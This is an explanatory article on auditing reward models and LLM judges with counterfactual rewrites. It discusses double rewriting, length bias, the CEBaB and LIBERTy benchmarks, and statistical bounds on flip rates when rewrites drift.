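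A method that pulled every estimate towards zero would also pass the first two tests, since the true effects were close to zero. The third test used helpfulness, which should raise the reward, and made it increasingly correlated with complexity. The double-rewrite estimate stayed positive and fairly constant, but nobody knew the true size of the effect.

The typo test also suits the method unusually well, because GPT-4o corrects typos whatever else it is changing. It shows that double rewriting can remove a consistent side effect, but it is weak evidence that the method can correct for facts that are only occasionally lost. The test is still useful because auditors can adapt it to their own data, by making a suspected off-target feature more common on one side of the comparison and checking whether the estimate moves. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

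### Does length bias shrink?

Researchers have often reported that reward models prefer long answers even when the extra words add nothing. Reber and colleagues found a much smaller effect of length with double rewriting than with the naive comparison, and they suggest that the apparent bias may come mainly from naive evaluation. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to remove an earlier model's length bias. The improvement was smaller than it appeared in the naive comparison, and the new model may have started penalising complexity.

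The naive comparison is a poor measure of length bias because long answers may also be more complete. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length is 0.040, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.010. Correcting for rewrite errors could explain the smaller estimate, but so could second rewrites that keep material the first rewrite added. In one published sample, the original lists "Smaller form factors available" as an advantage of solid-state drives. The longer rewrite explains what this means, and so does the second rewrite, which was supposed to be short.

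Part of that fall may be a real correction, since both rewrites also tidied up the original's formatting. But the two rewrites may differ less in length than the original and the first rewrite do, which would shrink the estimate even if length affected the reward model's scores. Reporting the average word counts of all three versions would help distinguish these explanations.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues applied double rewriting to length and four other features, with 100 questions for each. They also had three people judge each pair. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and their choices often conflicted with those of the majority of the three people. People and models judged the same texts, so a faulty rewrite can't by itself explain why they disagreed.

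This result is compatible with a small average effect of length, because 60.1% is not far above an even split. But a model with a weak average preference for length can still often disagree with people about which version is better. The longer versions may also contain new information. In an example from the paper, a sentence about the benefits of exercise gains a recommendation of "at least 30 minutes daily". Shortening the text again could remove that recommendation, and then the two rewrites would differ in content as well as length.

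Even a small preference can matter if developers train a language model to maximise the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. It also finds that efforts to reduce length bias are most likely to interact with flattery and expressed confidence. An evaluator who rewrites text to change its length should therefore check that the longer version doesn't also sound more confident.

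### Human-written counterfactuals as a reference

Tests that use artificial typos have a known answer, but tests of most other attributes don't. For those, researchers can have people write the counterfactuals and use the tested model's responses to them as a reference.

In *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), online workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change the opinion of the food, service, noise or ambiance and leave everything else alone, which produced a collection of 15,089 texts. Five other workers labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the chosen aspect had changed as intended.

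That figure measures only whether the edits achieved their goal. The labels would show an accidental change to another of the four aspects, but not to the price or the writer's tone. Many edits were also large, because removing every mention of the food can require rewriting most of a short review.

Later work found that counterfactuals written by language models did very well on CEBaB. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, argue that this partly measured how well models imitate human editing. They built a new benchmark in which the reference doesn't depend on human edits:

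1. They define how attributes affect each other, for example that a nurse's gender affects which department the nurse works in.
2. They draw a set of attributes, a background story and an outline, and GPT-4o turns them into a text.
3. They change one attribute, update everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again from the same story and outline.

They then tested ways of predicting how a model's output changes between the two texts. In one, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro edit the original and observed the model's response to the edited text. The average error was 0.55, where 0 is perfect. The best method, which looked for similar existing texts that had the new attribute, had an error of 0.34.

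This is a reason not to treat agreement with human edits as proof that a rewrite isolates an attribute. But the benchmark also measures something different from most bias tests. In one example, changing a nurse from male to female also moves the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care, because gender affects department in the benchmark's rules. A bias auditor would usually want the department to stay the same, but an edit that kept it would differ from the benchmark's reference.

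The wording of the instructions also affected the error. In a comparison on job applications, telling Gemini only which attribute to change gave an average error of 0.59, and telling it to keep every other listed attribute fixed gave 0.54. The paper's text names another prompt as the best, but this one has a lower average error in the published results. The improvement is small but takes no extra effort.

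Generated references can be faulty too. Human raters found that the texts expressed 94.2% of the intended attribute values overall, but only 84.7% in the job applications. Reber and colleagues say their method builds on work like CEBaB, but they didn't test it on that collection. Testing it there would show how double rewriting compares with human editing on attributes that have a real effect.

### Bounds on the flip rate

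Double rewriting works best for an average of signed differences, where an error that raises one score can offset an error that lowers another. A flip rate counts changes in both directions, so random errors in the two rewrites add flips instead of cancelling. An evaluator can still calculate how much the faulty pairs could have changed the flip rate.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pairs flipped and that the content drifted in 30, but nobody knows how many of those 30 flipped. If all of them did, only 20 of the 970 sound pairs flipped, or 2.1%. If none did, 50 of the 970 flipped, or 5.2%. With an observed flip rate f and a drifted share d,

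(f − d) ÷ (1 − d) ≤ flip rate among sound pairs ≤ f ÷ (1 − d)

The lower limit is zero if d is larger than f. Here are the limits for two flip rates and three shares of drifted pairs:

| Observed flip rate | 1% drifted | 3% drifted | 8% drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% to 5.1% | 2.1% to 5.2% | 0% to 5.4% |
| 40% | 39.4% to 40.4% | 38.1% to 41.2% | 34.8% to 43.5% |

These limits apply however the tested model reacts to drift. They don't include sampling error, which is about 1.4 percentage points either way for a 5% flip rate measured on 1,000 pairs.

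Economists have used similar bounds for data with errors since a 1995 paper by Horowitz and Manski. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that they distinguish contaminated data, in which errors are unrelated to the values of interest, from corrupted data, in which they may be related. The difference matters if the evaluator wants to know how often the model would have flipped if every rewrite had been sound.

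If drift is unrelated to how easily an item flips, the 970 sound pairs are representative, and the range of 2.1% to 5.2% applies to all the items. If drift mostly affects long or ambiguous items, which may also flip more easily, anywhere from none to all of the 30 faulty pairs might have flipped with sound rewrites. The total would then be between 20 and 80 flips, or 2% to 8% (f − d to f + d).

An evaluator can also calculate how much drift a conclusion could survive. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) describes this as a breakdown point, the largest share of bad data at which a claim still holds. For the claim that at least a share t of sound pairs flip, it is

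d = (f − t) ÷ (1 − t)

With f = 5%, the claim that at least 2% of sound pairs flip holds as long as the drift rate d is no more than about 3.1%. The weaker claim that some sound pairs flip holds as long as d is below 5%.

The bounds depend on the estimate of d, which is too low when checkers miss faults. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested whether LLM judges notice an altered qualifier, such as "often" changed to "always". Judges approved the faulty text 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the change was part of a broader rewrite than when it was the only edit. In the broader rewrites, GLM missed 18 of 78 altered passages and Gemma missed 61 of 77.

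If each of these judges flagged 3% of a set of rewrites with no false alarms, the true share of drifted rewrites at those catch rates would be about 3.9% with GLM and 14% with Gemma. For an observed flip rate of 5%, the lower limit would fall to 1.1% with GLM and zero with Gemma. Adding a checklist to the prompt helped a lot. Gemma then approved 19 of 80 altered passages, and the other three judges approved at most one each.

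Reviewers can replace the range with an estimate by reading the flipped pairs. In the earlier example of an adversarial audit, 57 of 1,000 pairs flipped and 30 were faulty, so the flip rate among sound pairs is between 2.8% and 5.9%. Once reviewers find that 18 of the flipped pairs were faulty, the estimate is 39 ÷ 970, or 4.0%.

### Dropping the faulty pairs

Evaluators often delete the pairs that fail a check and calculate the flip rate on the rest. With a perfect check, this gives the correct flip rate for the remaining pairs, but those pairs may no longer represent the original test. If rewriting changes the meaning of long triage messages more often, the remaining set contains too many short ones. The evaluator can partly correct for this by calculating separate flip rates for long and short messages and weighting them by their original shares. That works only if the faulty and sound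 pairs within each group are alike.

Survey researchers face a similar problem when they exclude participants who fail a question that tests whether they are paying attention. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, warn that this can introduce substantial bias. Attentive people sometimes fail the question, inattentive people sometimes pass it, and the experimental treatment can affect who passes. Similarly, a judge might reject more rewrites that change a man to a woman than the reverse, and dropping the rejected pairs would leave an unbalanced set.

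Requiring a pass on every one of several checks doesn't solve this. In one media literacy experiment, about 82% of participants passed each of three comprehension questions, but only 65.6% passed all three. Nakamura and Imai, who reanalysed the experiment, estimate that more than 65.6% had understood the material.

Their method uses the pattern of passes and failures instead. Three yes/no checks can give eight patterns of results, whose shares provide seven independent numbers. The simplest version also has seven unknowns: the true share of faulty items, and each check's rates of missed faults and false alarms. An evaluator could do the same with a human rater, an entailment test and an LLM judge to estimate d without assuming that any of them is always right.

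The calculation requires the three checks to make independent mistakes among rewrites that have the same recorded item features and are either all faulty or all sound. This is doubtful, because a subtle fault that escapes one checker is more likely to escape the others. If all three tend to miss altered qualifiers, the estimate of d will still be too low. Evaluators can test for this by seeding defects and counting how often the checkers miss the same ones.

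When only a few rewrites are faulty, say 30 of 1,000, the evaluator can correct them and run the tested model on them again, which keeps every item in the evaluation. The evaluator should repair unflipped pairs as well as flipped ones, since correcting just the flipped pairs could only lower the number of flips.
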